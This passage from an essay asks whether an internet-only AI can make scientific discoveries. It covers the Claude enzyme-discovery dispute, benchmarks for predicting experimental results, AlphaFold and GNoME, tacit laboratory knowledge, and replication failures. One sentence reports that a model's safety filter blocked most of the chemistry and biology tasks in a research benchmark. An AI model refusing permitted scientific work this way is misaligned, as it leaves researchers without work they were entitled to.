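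The agents then did some validation without a laboratory, using raw data from a 2022 experiment in which other researchers had recorded the RNA in infected bacteria, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). The data showed high levels of RNA from the repeats, which suggests that the row isn't just leftover DNA. Anthropic's scientists then found in their own laboratory that the row produces a series of distinct short RNAs. People carried out all of those experiments, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. Nobody yet knows what the system is for, or whether it can edit genes.

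Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same systems for four years. He first came across the enzymes in 2022, and a 2023 patent filing lists him as a co-inventor. His group had identified the repeats more than a year before Anthropic's announcement, partly from the same 2022 data. They hadn't published, but they had shared drafts and findings with Claude while using it for their work. The New York Times reviewed messages and figures that seem to support this account. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said he had been talking to Mestre about the systems for years.

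Mestre has therefore made a good case that Claude wasn't the first to find them. Whether his work helped Claude is much less clear. Anthropic said it hadn't trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists couldn't see them. Mestre told CNN, in a report that Scripps News carried as *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, that he couldn't show Anthropic had taken his work. He thought it more plausible that the search had involved more prior knowledge and human direction than the word "autonomous" suggests. Anthropic gave the agents five example enzymes but hasn't published its exact prompts, so outsiders can't judge how much the instructions narrowed the search.

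Whichever account is right, someone could find the pattern in public data by computation, and people had already noticed it but not published it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that a Stanford team had independently described a comparable system, so several groups were already searching the same area. Anthropic says the agents' 21 hours of analysis would have taken an expert weeks or months. That is a useful saving of time, but in this case people with ordinary tools had found the pattern a year earlier.

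### Do the combinations run out?

Two studies suggest that current AI systems tend to stay close to where they start, so they may not keep finding new combinations for as long as they run, even if most unnoticed discoveries are combinations. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, had AI research agents generate 219,655 ideas across 155 research areas. Each batch began with five related papers, and most of the agents could search for more. They then placed every idea in a mathematical space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. The AI ideas were on average 0.322 from the centre of their starting papers, while later human papers that cited those papers were 0.410 away. The AI ideas were also more similar to one another than the human papers were, in every field except mathematics.

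The comparison favours the humans a little, since later authors could use results that didn't exist when the starting papers came out. Four of the five language models were also small, but the ideas from GPT-5.4, the only large one, were the closest to the starting papers, so a stronger model doesn't necessarily produce more distant ideas. Distance also doesn't measure quality, because a nonsensical idea can be far from the literature too.

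Pal, Sourav and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Native Reinforcement Learning Enables Traceable Scientific Hypothesis Generation through Conceptual Recombination*, trained models to build maps of concepts from materials science and the connections between them. DeBardeleben describes runs of up to 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds, new concepts no longer took the map farther from its starting point, though the number of concepts and the long-range connections between them kept growing. Pal and colleagues conclude that extra computing mainly recombines ideas within "a bounded semantic space".

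A bounded space can still contain many discoveries. A map of 1,000 concepts has 499,500 possible pairs, and Swanson's fish-oil link connected two concepts already familiar in medicine. The limit matters more for discoveries that need a concept nobody has yet, as the discovery of X-rays did in 1894. DeBardeleben suggests that after a few hundred rounds, a new starting point or an experiment may be more useful than another round. An internet-only AI can try any number of new starting points, but it can't run experiments.

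### Estimating the reserve

Nobody has measured how many correct and useful links remain to be found in published papers and data. The number probably depends on the kind of discovery. Existing data clearly contain many uncatalogued viruses, enzymes and other natural things, since a single search multiplied the number of known RNA viruses by ten. But almost forty years of literature-based discovery have produced very few treatments that doctors use. This might be because there are few good ones to find, or because hardly anyone has tested the candidates, which are accumulating much faster than laboratories can test them.

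The most direct way to estimate how many discoveries lie unnoticed would be to test a random sample. Suppose an AI lists a million links as probably true, and researchers test 300 of them chosen at random. If six hold up, the list contains roughly 20,000 true links, with a plausible range of about 7,000 to 43,000. The successes of Co-Scientist and Robin can't be used for this estimate because they didn't come from a random sample. Testing one would also be expensive, because the laboratory would spend most of its time on links that nobody thought especially promising.

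Publication dates offer an easier estimate. When somebody publishes a link between two older findings, a reader can look up how long both had been in print. If scientists make 1,000 such links a year and the average delay is ten years, about 10,000 are waiting to be found at any time, just as a shop with 100 customers an hour, each staying half an hour, has about 50 people inside. This method misses links that nobody ever finds, so it gives a minimum.

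Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. The same method would work for two independent searches of one database. If one search finds 100 true links, the other finds 80, and 20 are on both lists, then the first search found a quarter of what the second did. It probably also found about a quarter of all the links, which gives a total of 400. The searches must not share information. If Mestre's unpublished findings did reach Claude, the overlap between his search and Claude's would be too large, and the estimate would be too low. The same error would occur if both searches favoured conspicuous patterns, such as rows of repeats. Researchers would also have to test the links on each list, because false ones that appear on only one would make the estimate too high.

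## Can a model predict an experiment's result without running it?

Testing a random sample of proposed links is expensive because somebody has to run the experiments. If an AI could predict the results accurately enough, it could skip most of those experiments, and having no laboratory would matter much less. Otherwise it would have a long list of proposed links and no good way to tell which are right.

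Predictions can replace experiments even if some of them are wrong. Suppose a manufacturer wants a paint that prevents rust, and 99 per cent of the paints a model recommends do. Testing them would catch one failure in a hundred, and accepting that failure may be cheaper than testing. If only 60 per cent worked, testing would catch 40 failures in a hundred, so it would be more likely to be worth its cost. A hospital might insist on testing a drug even if 99 per cent of the drugs a model recommends work, because a failure could kill someone.

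### Picking out the real abstract

BrainBench, an early test of this ability, uses pairs of abstracts, the summaries of scientific papers. Each pair contains a real abstract and a copy in which somebody has changed the result but kept the text coherent. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) report in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* that language models picked the real abstract 81.4 per cent of the time on average, compared with 63.4 per cent for 171 neuroscientists. Counting only answers from neuroscientists who rated themselves most expert on a question raised the human score to 66.2 per cent.

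The researchers measured how improbable the wording of each of the two abstracts was under each model, and counted the less improbable one as the model's answer. A model that had memorised the papers would have had an unfair advantage, so they also looked for passages that a model could predict easily but an ordinary compression program could not shrink much. The Gettysburg Address showed that pattern, but the abstracts didn't.

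Choosing between two abstracts is still much easier than predicting an experiment. Scientists write an abstract after they know the result, so the opening sentences tend to lead up to it, and a changed result may fit them badly. The models did much worse when they saw only the changed sentences. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues take this as evidence that the models use information about the background and methods, but a model that relied on hints in the surrounding wording would also do worse. *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, a 2024 follow-up, reports that models trained on reversed text also did very well on BrainBench. That suggests a model can succeed by recognising statistical patterns in scientific writing, without reasoning from an experiment's set-up to its outcome.

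The two-choice format also removes most of the possible answers. Tossing a coin would get half the questions right, whereas a chemist who wants to know how 13 additives compare in a reaction faces about six billion possible rankings. A model can also score well without predicting any unexpected results. If 80 of every 100 experiments turn out as specialists expect, a model that always predicts the expected result will score 80 per cent, yet surprises are a large part of the reason for doing experiments.

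### Forecasting what people will do

Social scientists have also asked models to forecast the size of an effect. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 (released in 2023) simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments, in which different people typically read different messages and then answer the same questions. The correlation between the predicted and measured effects was 0.85 out of a maximum of 1, and human forecasters did no better. According to *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), the correlation was about as high for unpublished studies that GPT-4 couldn't have seen in training. It was low for field experiments, which change something in people's ordinary lives, and for differences between demographic groups.

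A correlation can be high even if every prediction is too large by the same factor. Steve Bickley, of Queensland University of Technology, writes in a commentary on the published study that the effects GPT-4 predicted were about twice as large as the real ones. A campaign could use such forecasts to choose the better of two messages, but not to decide whether either was worth paying for. Combining the model's forecasts with people's gave better forecasts than using either alone.

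More recent models are better at predicting the size of an effect. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the plans that economists register before they start a trial. The models had no web access, and she counted only results that became public after each model's training data ended. GPT-6 Astra forecast 862 effects from 21 papers with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, or about five points on an exam where pupils' scores have a standard deviation of 100 points. Guessing, for each paper, the average effect in the other papers would have given a median error of 0.082.

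Most of the real effects were small, so a forecast of no effect was often nearly right. Astra's average squared error, which gives more weight to large misses, was a little over half that of always forecasting zero.

Astra's forecasts were about as accurate as a simple trial with 140 people in each of two groups. Their average squared error was 0.0145 after Vivalt subtracted the random error in the trials being forecast, and a simple trial comparing two groups of n people has an expected squared error of 2/n on the same scale. The comparison is rough because a few papers with large misses account for much of the error. It suggests that the forecast could often replace a small pilot study, but not a trial with thousands of people.

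If a model can forecast results this well, Vivalt asks, what do she and other economists gain from research that only modestly changes what they already believed? She suggests that they pursue more ambitious projects.

The forecasts depend heavily on earlier measurements, though. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) improved its models' predictions by training them further on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments.

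Predictions also get worse in new conditions, which are usually the ones scientists want to know about. *Snake Oil or Panacea?* (Schlegelmilch and Dome, 2026) found that some models of human behaviour fitted existing data well but failed badly in new experimental conditions, sometimes predicting the opposite of the true relationship.

A model can imitate people convincingly and still be wrong about what would change their behaviour. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) had three small, older models imitate 59,508 people from 62 countries in a study of climate messages. The models matched individual answers about as well as simple regressions fitted to real responses. But their estimates of the messages' effects were off by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 4 for the regressions. The models did worst on people's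 actions, as opposed to what they said. Among real participants, believing in climate change correlated only weakly with acting on it (0.11), but in one model's simulated responses the correlation was 0.39.

### Forecasting what a laboratory will measure

Forecasts of laboratory results are less accurate. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The questions came from papers published after 31 March 2025, and the models had no web search, so that they couldn't look up the answers. The models got between 14 and 26 per cent of the questions right, and human experts got about 20 per cent right in their own subfields.

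Those scores overstate how well the models can predict results, because guessing earns some of the marks. About 40 per cent of the questions were multiple choice with three or four options. If each has one right answer, guessing on those and leaving the rest blank would score at least 10 per cent on average. The models in the study, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are now out of date, and newer ones may do better.

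The experts were much better than the models at judging which results were predictable. They got about 5 per cent right when they thought a question needed an experiment and about 80 per cent right when they thought reasoning would be enough, so a laboratory could use their ratings to decide which experiments to skip. The models got about 20 per cent right whatever rating they gave. This weakness may be specific to those models or that kind of question, because the neuroscience models and Vivalt's economic forecasters tended to be less accurate when they were less certain.

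*Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) describes a benchmark that gives AI agents more help. Each agent can search the web, install scientific software and run calculations for up to eight hours. It then ranks a set of experiments by their results, for example 13 versions of a copper-catalysed reaction by how much product each gives. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random rankings average 0.

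Claude Opus 5.5 got the best score, 0.478, on 100 tasks from recently published papers, but it completed only 44 of them because its safety filter blocked most of the chemistry and biology tasks. GPT-6 Astra completed all 100 and scored 0.431. In a typical run, an agent put 64 per cent of pairs of experiments in the right order. The tasks are probably harder than average, because Tu and colleagues chose many of them partly by how difficult Astra found them and left out easy trends such as rising doses.

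Because the agents could search the web, the researchers hid the names of the source papers, monitored the searches and told agents to stop if they came across the answers. They also set 16 tasks based on their own unpublished experiments. Twelve of the thirteen agent set-ups did better than chance on these tasks.

Two of the unpublished tasks used similar sets of battery electrolytes, the liquids that carry ions between a battery's electrodes. When agents ranked the electrolytes by how well they conduct, every set-up scored between 0.89 and 0.95. When agents ranked them by the range of voltages they can withstand, scores were between −0.55 and 0.07, no better than guessing. Conductivity probably follows fairly simply from known properties of the solvents, such as how thick they are, while the voltage range depends on reactions at the electrodes. Whether a model can replace a measurement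 therefore depends on which property is being measured, even for the same liquid.

More computing didn't help much. Astra typically worked almost five times as long at its highest setting as at its medium setting and did no better. The agents' rankings also correlated more with one another (0.52) than with the measured results (0.33). If the agents share mistaken assumptions, asking more agents won't correct them. These results are evidence against the idea that an AI could make up for a missing laboratory by thinking longer, at least with current models.

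Longer reasoning did help models predict results in machine-learning research. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which models proposed changes to programs from eight old data-science competitions, and five models predicted how each change would affect the score. The researchers ran the experiments themselves, so the results weren't online, although people had discussed the competitions there for years. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82 per cent of 269 ideas. Its predictions accounted for 49 per cent of the variation in results at its highest reasoning setting and 35 per cent at its lowest. The model can read the program whose result it is predicting, so it can use the extra reasoning to work out what a change would do. An agent predicting a chemical reaction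 often lacks equivalent information.

Even so, the best model underestimated large changes by about 40 per cent. Bansal and colleagues calculate that choosing the idea it ranked highest would give about 70 per cent of the improvement that the best idea would give over an average one. Under the same assumptions, the best score on the laboratory tasks corresponds to about 50 per cent. Such predictions are good enough to decide what to test first, but researchers would still learn a lot from running the tests.

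### What AlphaFold learned from

AlphaFold, which the reader in the forum thread cited in Bensinger's favour, is a much stronger case than any of these forecasts. It predicts where each atom of a folded protein sits from the protein's sequence of amino acids (its building blocks) and the sequences of related proteins from other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so pairs that change together are probably close together.

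AlphaFold learned to turn these clues into shapes from about 170,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that started with seven in 1971. Laboratories had determined most of them by growing protein crystals and measuring how the crystals scattered X-rays. Kohli (2026), who leads scientific research at Google DeepMind, the company that built AlphaFold, writes in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* that a single structure can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. People who run the archive use a lower average of about $100,000. At that price, redoing all 170,000 experiments would cost about $17 billion.

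The field also had a very good test, a contest called CASP. Entrants predict the structures of proteins from their sequences. Laboratories have already solved these structures but not yet published them, so nobody can look up the answers. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 typically placed a protein's backbone to within about one ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the width of an atom, and the next best entry's error was nearly three times as large. Channing and Ghosh (2025), in *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem*, consider the contest critical to AlphaFold's success because it gave researchers a clear problem and a consistent measure of progress. They point out that most fields lack comparable data.

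Google DeepMind has published AlphaFold's predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, over a thousand for every structure the model was trained on. Laboratories could have measured only a tiny fraction of those. In this case, prediction has replaced measurement for many everyday purposes, such as finding the rough shape of an unfamiliar protein.

The predictions are less complete than that number suggests. In the predictions for human proteins that Google DeepMind released in 2021, 58 per cent of the amino acids were reliably placed, according to AlphaFold's confidence scores. Many of the others are in flexible stretches that have no fixed shape. AlphaFold usually predicts one shape for each protein, although some proteins work by switching between several. It also often fails to show how a single mutation disrupts folding. AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins bind to DNA and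 to small molecules, but Kohli says that how proteins move and what they do are still open questions.

A wrong prediction can also look reliable. In 2023 Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions with measurements from protein crystals. Most of the high-confidence parts agreed well, but roughly a tenth had errors large enough to mislead someone designing a drug. The researchers concluded that scientists should treat the predictions as hypotheses that speed up experiments but don't replace them.

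AlphaFold seems to have redirected laboratory work more than reduced it. Laboratories kept adding thousands of structures a year to the Protein Data Bank after AlphaFold 2 appeared, and the total passed 200,000 in January 2023. The Innovation Growth Lab, which studies research policy, found that scientists who used AlphaFold 2 increased their submissions of new experimental structures by more than 40 per cent, and that these structures were less similar to known ones. Early users of a new tool may already be unusually productive, so AlphaFold may not have caused the whole increase.

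When researchers scan a protein crystal with X-rays, the detector records how bright the scattered waves are but not how they line up. Researchers need a rough model of the protein to fill in that missing information. AlphaFold often supplies one, so crystals that used to be impossible to interpret now give usable results.

### Cells and crystals

Biologists would like a similar model for cells that predicts how switching one gene on or off changes the activity of every gene, but they have far less data suited to building one. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which makes about 200 million possible pairs, and the effects differ between kinds of cell. Channing and Ghosh note that a typical cancer study may measure 10,000 genes in only 100 patients, so thousands of patterns can fit the patients' data by chance.

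In 2025 Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders compared several large cell models with very simple methods. They used data from an experiment in which researchers had switched on 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes together. To predict a pair's effect, their simplest method added the effects measured for each gene alone. If gene A doubles the activity of a third gene and gene B triples it, the method predicts a sixfold increase when both are switched on, because it adds the effects on a logarithmic scale. None of the large models predicted the effects of the pairs as well as this method did. The models were also poor at finding the pairs for which adding fails, which are the pairs that interest biologists most.

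For genes that nobody had switched on in the training data, the large models didn't consistently beat a simple linear formula or even the average effect of the other genes. The formula improved when the researchers gave it results from other experiments that had altered genes. Data from millions of undisturbed cells helped much less, as one would expect, because it is hard to work out causes from passive records. Also in 2025, the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, announced a model trained partly on more than 100 million cells from gene-altering experiments and reported that it beat simple methods. If that result holds up, the improvement came from collecting the right measurements.

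Predicting crystals raises another problem, because a model can be accurate about something slightly different from what chemists want to know. GNoME, another Google DeepMind system, learned from about 48,000 stable materials, of which laboratories had found 20,000 and calculations the rest. It then proposed 2.2 million new crystals and predicted that 380,000 would be stable. Kohli estimates that this equals 800 years of scientific progress, but says that laboratories must make and test the promising ones. "Stable" here means that, according to a calculation, the crystal wouldn't lower its energy by breaking up into other compounds. A crystal can be stable in this sense without anyone knowing how to make it or having a use for it.

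Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials scientists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, reviewed the list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Thousands of the listed compounds contained radioactive elements so scarce that hardly anyone could work with them.

In 2023 the builders of A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. The targets were chosen with the help of calculations from Google DeepMind. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that the lab had made no new materials. The calculations were for crystals in which each metal has its own positions, but at furnace temperatures similar metals often mix at random over the same positions. A mixed crystal can produce almost the same X-ray pattern as an unmixed one. The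 critics thought that about two-thirds of the successes were probably known compounds with mixed metals, not the predicted crystals.

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, replied that it was meant to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better. I think the critics have the better case on novelty, although they didn't show that the robots had made nothing. The dispute also shows that a predicted crystal can be hard to check, even for people who have the sample.

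### Simulating the experiment

A physical simulation starts from known laws instead of patterns in old results, so in principle it could handle cases unlike any studied before. For materials and molecules, scientists mostly use density functional theory. As described earlier, a full description of 28 electrons on a coarse grid needs 10^84 numbers. Density functional theory works with the electron density instead, which needs one number at each point, or 1,000 on the same grid. In principle this loses nothing, but nobody knows a usable exact form for one term in the equations, which covers part of how the electrons affect one another, so scientists approximate it.

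Small errors in that term can have large effects because the speed of a chemical reaction depends exponentially on the energy needed to start it. At room temperature, an error of one kilocalorie per mole in that energy changes the predicted speed about fivefold, and an error of three changes it about 160-fold. Errors of several kilocalories are common with the approximations that require less computation. The theory is least reliable where electrons affect one another strongly. For instance, the standard approximations predict that the parent compound of the first high-temperature superconductors is a metal, but it is an insulator. Channing and Ghosh include faster density functional calculations and better methods for strongly interacting electrons among the problems whose solutions would help many fields at once.

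Simulating motion also takes a lot of computing because each step covers so little time. A program that follows every atom in a protein typically advances about two millionths of a billionth of a second per step, so it needs 500 billion steps to cover a thousandth of a second, and many proteins take longer than that to do their work.

The person or AI running a simulation also has to choose the right thing to simulate. Tu and colleagues found that when agents ran quantum-chemistry calculations and still ranked the experiments badly, they had typically calculated something easy to compute that didn't determine the result. Some of these agents had started with a good ranking and made it worse.

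### Where prediction has taken over

Engineers have replaced many experiments with calculations. Boeing tested 77 wing designs in wind tunnels for its 767 airliner, but only 11 for the 787 a generation later, because by then it could rule out most designs by simulating the airflow. The United States hasn't exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992. Its physicists rely on simulations, which they check against records of more than 1,000 earlier tests and against laboratory experiments.

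In both cases people already had many measurements of very similar objects, and past comparisons had shown how large the errors were likely to be. AlphaFold had the same advantages. Predictions are much less trustworthy when the new case is unlike the old ones, as a wing of a completely new shape would be. The consequences of a mistake also matter. Boeing could tolerate discarding a good wing by accident, but it still had to fly the finished aircraft before regulators would let it carry passengers.

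An internet-only AI can use public measurements to predict the results of some experiments. It can run AlphaFold today, and it may be able to build similar models from other archives that nobody has fully used. It can test those models on results it has set aside or that laboratories publish later. But it can't take new measurements, so it can't create a missing archive or find out how often its predictions fail in conditions nobody has measured. Predicting how cells respond to gene changes as reliably as AlphaFold predicts protein shapes will probably require somebody to alter genes in many more kinds of cell and record what happens.

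## What does a laboratory know that the internet does not?

The public record lacks some measurements, such as the effects of most pairs of genes on a cell, and a great deal that laboratories and companies know but haven't posted. An internet-only AI could use much of that knowledge as soon as people published it. But some of it is hard to put into words, and publishing can't reveal facts that nobody knows.

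| What is missing | Who has it now | Could more openness supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Practical skill | People who have done the work | Partly, through film and detailed notes |
| Full methods | The original experimenters, if they kept records | Mostly |
| Failed experiments | The laboratories that ran them | Yes, if somebody wrote them down |
| Private data | Companies, hospitals and governments | Yes, where law and privacy allow |
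| Measurements nobody has made | Nobody | No, somebody has to run the experiment |

### Learning to build a laser

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people acquire by doing and don't fully write down. The sociologist Harry Collins, in *The TEA Set* (1974), studied it in seven British laboratories that were trying to copy a new Canadian gas laser. Anyone who had already built the simplest version could make another in a few days. But nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The successful builders had visited or telephoned a laboratory that had one, or taken on somebody who had worked in such a laboratory. One group built what looked like an exact copy, couldn't get it to work and gave up.

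The laboratories lacked more than skill. They were competing, and a member of the Canadian group told Collins that an article always shows that its authors have done something, but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it".

In other cases the experts didn't know what mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that they needed very precise machining, which a second laboratory found impossible. But a third had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and a fourth had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. Another laser worked because of a property of its transformer that builders had thought insignificant, so even a completely frank article would have left it out.

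This was a small study of one device, and Collins accepted that somebody might still build the laser from publications. He later described a similar case in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (2000). Russian physicists had measured how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating, and Western laboratories took twenty years to reproduce the result, partly because they lacked the Russians' unwritten skills.

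In the Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge* (2021), Collins compared science to learning a language or culture. That comparison is less discouraging for an AI now than it would have been in the 1970s, because language models have learned languages from text alone. But they learned from billions of sentences, and nobody has published a comparable record of people adjusting lasers.

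### What beginners can learn from a screen

A randomised trial has since tested how far written help gets people in laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks in an equipped laboratory, with no teacher. Half could use the internet but no AI, and the rest could use both the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025.

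Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, as did five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, the results are compatible with anything from AI cutting the chance of success by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. The models tested are more than a year old, so the trial is weak evidence about what current ones could do.

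The individual tasks are more informative. In one, participants had to keep human cells alive and growing, which requires sterile technique and the ability to judge by sight whether cells are healthy. In the internet-only group, 55 per cent succeeded, as did 69 per cent of the group with AI, although the researchers had expected the task to be difficult without a mentor. The difference between the groups could be due to chance. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, so online videos already seem to convey some tacit knowledge.

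In another task, assembling pieces of DNA, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. These were errors in explicit knowledge, which newer models may have corrected. Hong and colleagues had no group with an experienced teacher, so their trial can't show how much personal instruction would have helped.

### Can people write their skills down?

Google DeepMind accepts that language models lack the craft that scientists build up over years, but argues that people can now pass some of it on as "skills". A skill is a set of instructions, often in a simple text file, for how an AI agent should do a task and what it should produce. Natasha Latysheva, a computational biologist at the company, has turned parts of her research process into skills. Laboratories can also give their agents access to old notebooks.

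Latysheva's field is easier to write down than most because much of its work already happens on a computer. Nautilus' *Why Robots Still Can't Do Science* quotes Grace Chahyadinata, a Harvard graduate student who has implanted lenses in mouse brains hundreds of times. She calls good surgery "more of an art than a science". A surgeon can write down only the cues she knows she is using, though film and sensor readings might capture some of the others.

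The lasers partly support both views. By 1974, one unusually detailed article included scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory that set out to follow it still telephoned the authors first to check the measurements, and changed the electrode material after the call. Skills and notebooks may well make such calls rarer. But they will help an internet-only AI only if laboratories post them publicly, and Google DeepMind describes laboratories sharing their notebooks securely with their own agents.

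### Methods too brief to repeat

Published papers often leave out details needed to repeat their experiments. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out in 2013 to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) reports that the team had to ask the original authors for details of every experiment. The missing details included the catalogue numbers of materials, how densely to grow the cells, and how many cells to inject into a mouse.

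The original scientists were very or extremely helpful for 41 per cent of the experiments, but for 32 per cent they gave no help or didn't reply. The team also needed the original data to calculate the size of each effect. It found public data for only four experiments, and for 68 per cent it got none even after asking. Once laboratory work began, 67 per cent of the protocols needed changes, and the team could make only 41 per cent of those changes. It eventually repeated 50 experiments from 23 papers.

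An internet-only AI can't write to the original researchers. It could fill the gaps with standard practice, as the replication team sometimes did, and often that would be good enough. But if an experiment based on its guesses failed, nobody would know whether the original claim was false or one of the guesses was wrong. Journals could remove much of this difficulty by publishing full protocols and data, which would cost little compared with the experiments.

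### How often the results hold up

*Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) reports that the 50 repeated experiments gave much weaker results than the originals. The median size of the positive effects was 85 per cent smaller in the replications, and 92 per cent of the repeated effects were smaller. About four in five pointed in the same direction as the original, but chance alone would have produced half. Only 40 per cent of the positive effects passed at least three of five yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the effect was statistically significant again.

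Two drug companies had already reported worse results. Begley and Ellis wrote in 2012 that scientists at the biotechnology company Amgen had tried to confirm 53 landmark papers, mostly in cancer research, and succeeded with six. When they couldn't confirm a result, they contacted the original researchers and sometimes repeated the experiment in the original laboratory. At the German company Bayer, scientists who reviewed 67 projects could confirm only about a quarter of the published findings well enough to continue the projects. Amgen deliberately chose papers that reported something completely new, so its failure rate is probably higher than the rate for ordinary papers.

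A failed replication doesn't prove that the original claim was false, since the repeat may have gone wrong. Still, an AI that takes papers at face value will make many mistakes. A link like Swanson's between fish oil and Raynaud's disease depends on two published findings. If each had a 40 per cent chance of holding up, as the cancer effects did, both would hold up about one time in six.

### Failures in the drawer

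Such replications are disappointing partly because scientists tend to publish successes. Begley and Ellis report that some scientists whose findings failed to replicate admitted to showing only the experiments that supported their hypothesis.

Suppose twenty laboratories test a drug that does nothing, and each has a 5 per cent chance of a positive result by luck. On average one will get a positive result, and it may be the only one to publish. If a drug that worked would give a positive result 80 per cent of the time, that paper seems to favour the drug by 16 to 1. But somebody who knew about all twenty tests would conclude that the drug almost certainly doesn't work, because a drug that worked should have succeeded in about sixteen. Even a better reasoner who had only that paper could suspect other tests but couldn't know how many there were.

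In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues measured the effect of selective publication on 74 trials of antidepressants. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had seen all of them, judged 38 to be positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36, 22 never appeared in a journal and 11 appeared in a form that made them look positive. A reader of the journals would therefore have thought that 94 per cent of the trials succeeded, when the real figure was 51 per cent. The FDA now posts its reviews of many approved drugs online, so an internet-only AI could make the same comparison for those drugs.

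Few other fields have a regulator that collects the failures. In 2016 chemists at Haverford College trained a model on nearly 4,000 reactions from laboratory notebooks, including many that had failed. The conditions it recommended for making new compounds worked 89 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for conditions chosen by experienced chemists. Laboratories could post such notebooks online now, but a failure is useful only if someone recorded what they did.

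### Data behind a password

For commercial reasons, Amgen and Bayer published very little about which findings had failed or how they had tested them. An AI can read that 47 of the 53 landmark papers failed, but it can't look up which ones, even though that list alone could save other laboratories years of work.

Companies hold far more than replication results. In a European project called MELLODDY, ten drug companies jointly trained models on more than 2.6 billion measurements of how chemical compounds act, without showing one another their data. ChEMBL, a large public database of such measurements, has about 20 million. Many of the companies' measurements were quick, rough tests, so the private collection isn't 130 times as useful. But every company's predictions improved when its models also learned from the others' data.

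Governments also withhold results. The Canadian defence laboratory had its laser working in early 1968 and kept it classified for two years, so a reader in 1969 could have found strong arguments that such a laser was impossible and no sign that one existed. There are better reasons to restrict patients' records and some data about viruses. Google DeepMind suggests giving AI agents the kind of controlled access that OpenSAFELY, a British system, gives researchers who analyse health records. An AI with that access would no longer be limited to public data, but it still wouldn't need a laboratory.

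### Checking a paper without repeating it

A reader who can't repeat an experiment can still look for signs of carelessness. Begley and Ellis found that when a paper's results were confirmed, the researchers had paid close attention to controls, materials and their own biases, and had described all their data. In a talk to the US president's science advisers, Begley (2014) cited his list of six warning signs, including experimenters who knew which samples had been treated and experiments that nobody repeated.

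Arithmetic can expose other problems. If 20 people each give a whole-number rating, their average must be a multiple of 0.05, so a reported average of 3.47 is impossible. Nick Brown and James Heathers applied this test to 71 psychology papers in 2016 and found at least one impossible average in about half of them. An AI could run such checks on every published paper, though many of the mistakes it found would be harmless misprints.

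AI systems can also look for mistakes that take more understanding to detect. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker from GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 published papers about AI. Human reviewers examined 316 of the mistakes it reported and agreed with 83 per cent of them. The checker also found 60 per cent of 90 mistakes that the researchers had planted. It found that one paper overstated the size of a dataset a hundredfold, which it could detect only because it had information about the dataset from outside the paper.

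Mistakes that undermine a paper's main claim seem harder to find. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) planted such errors in papers, and GPT-5, the best model tested, located 39 per cent of them when allowed ten guesses per paper. Newer models may do better.

Another difficulty is that models can flag errors in so many papers that the warnings don't help readers decide which ones to distrust. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), three smaller models reported "clear errors" in most of the articles they read. Those reports may have been correct, since Bianchi and colleagues' checker reported at least one mistake in 99 per cent of papers.

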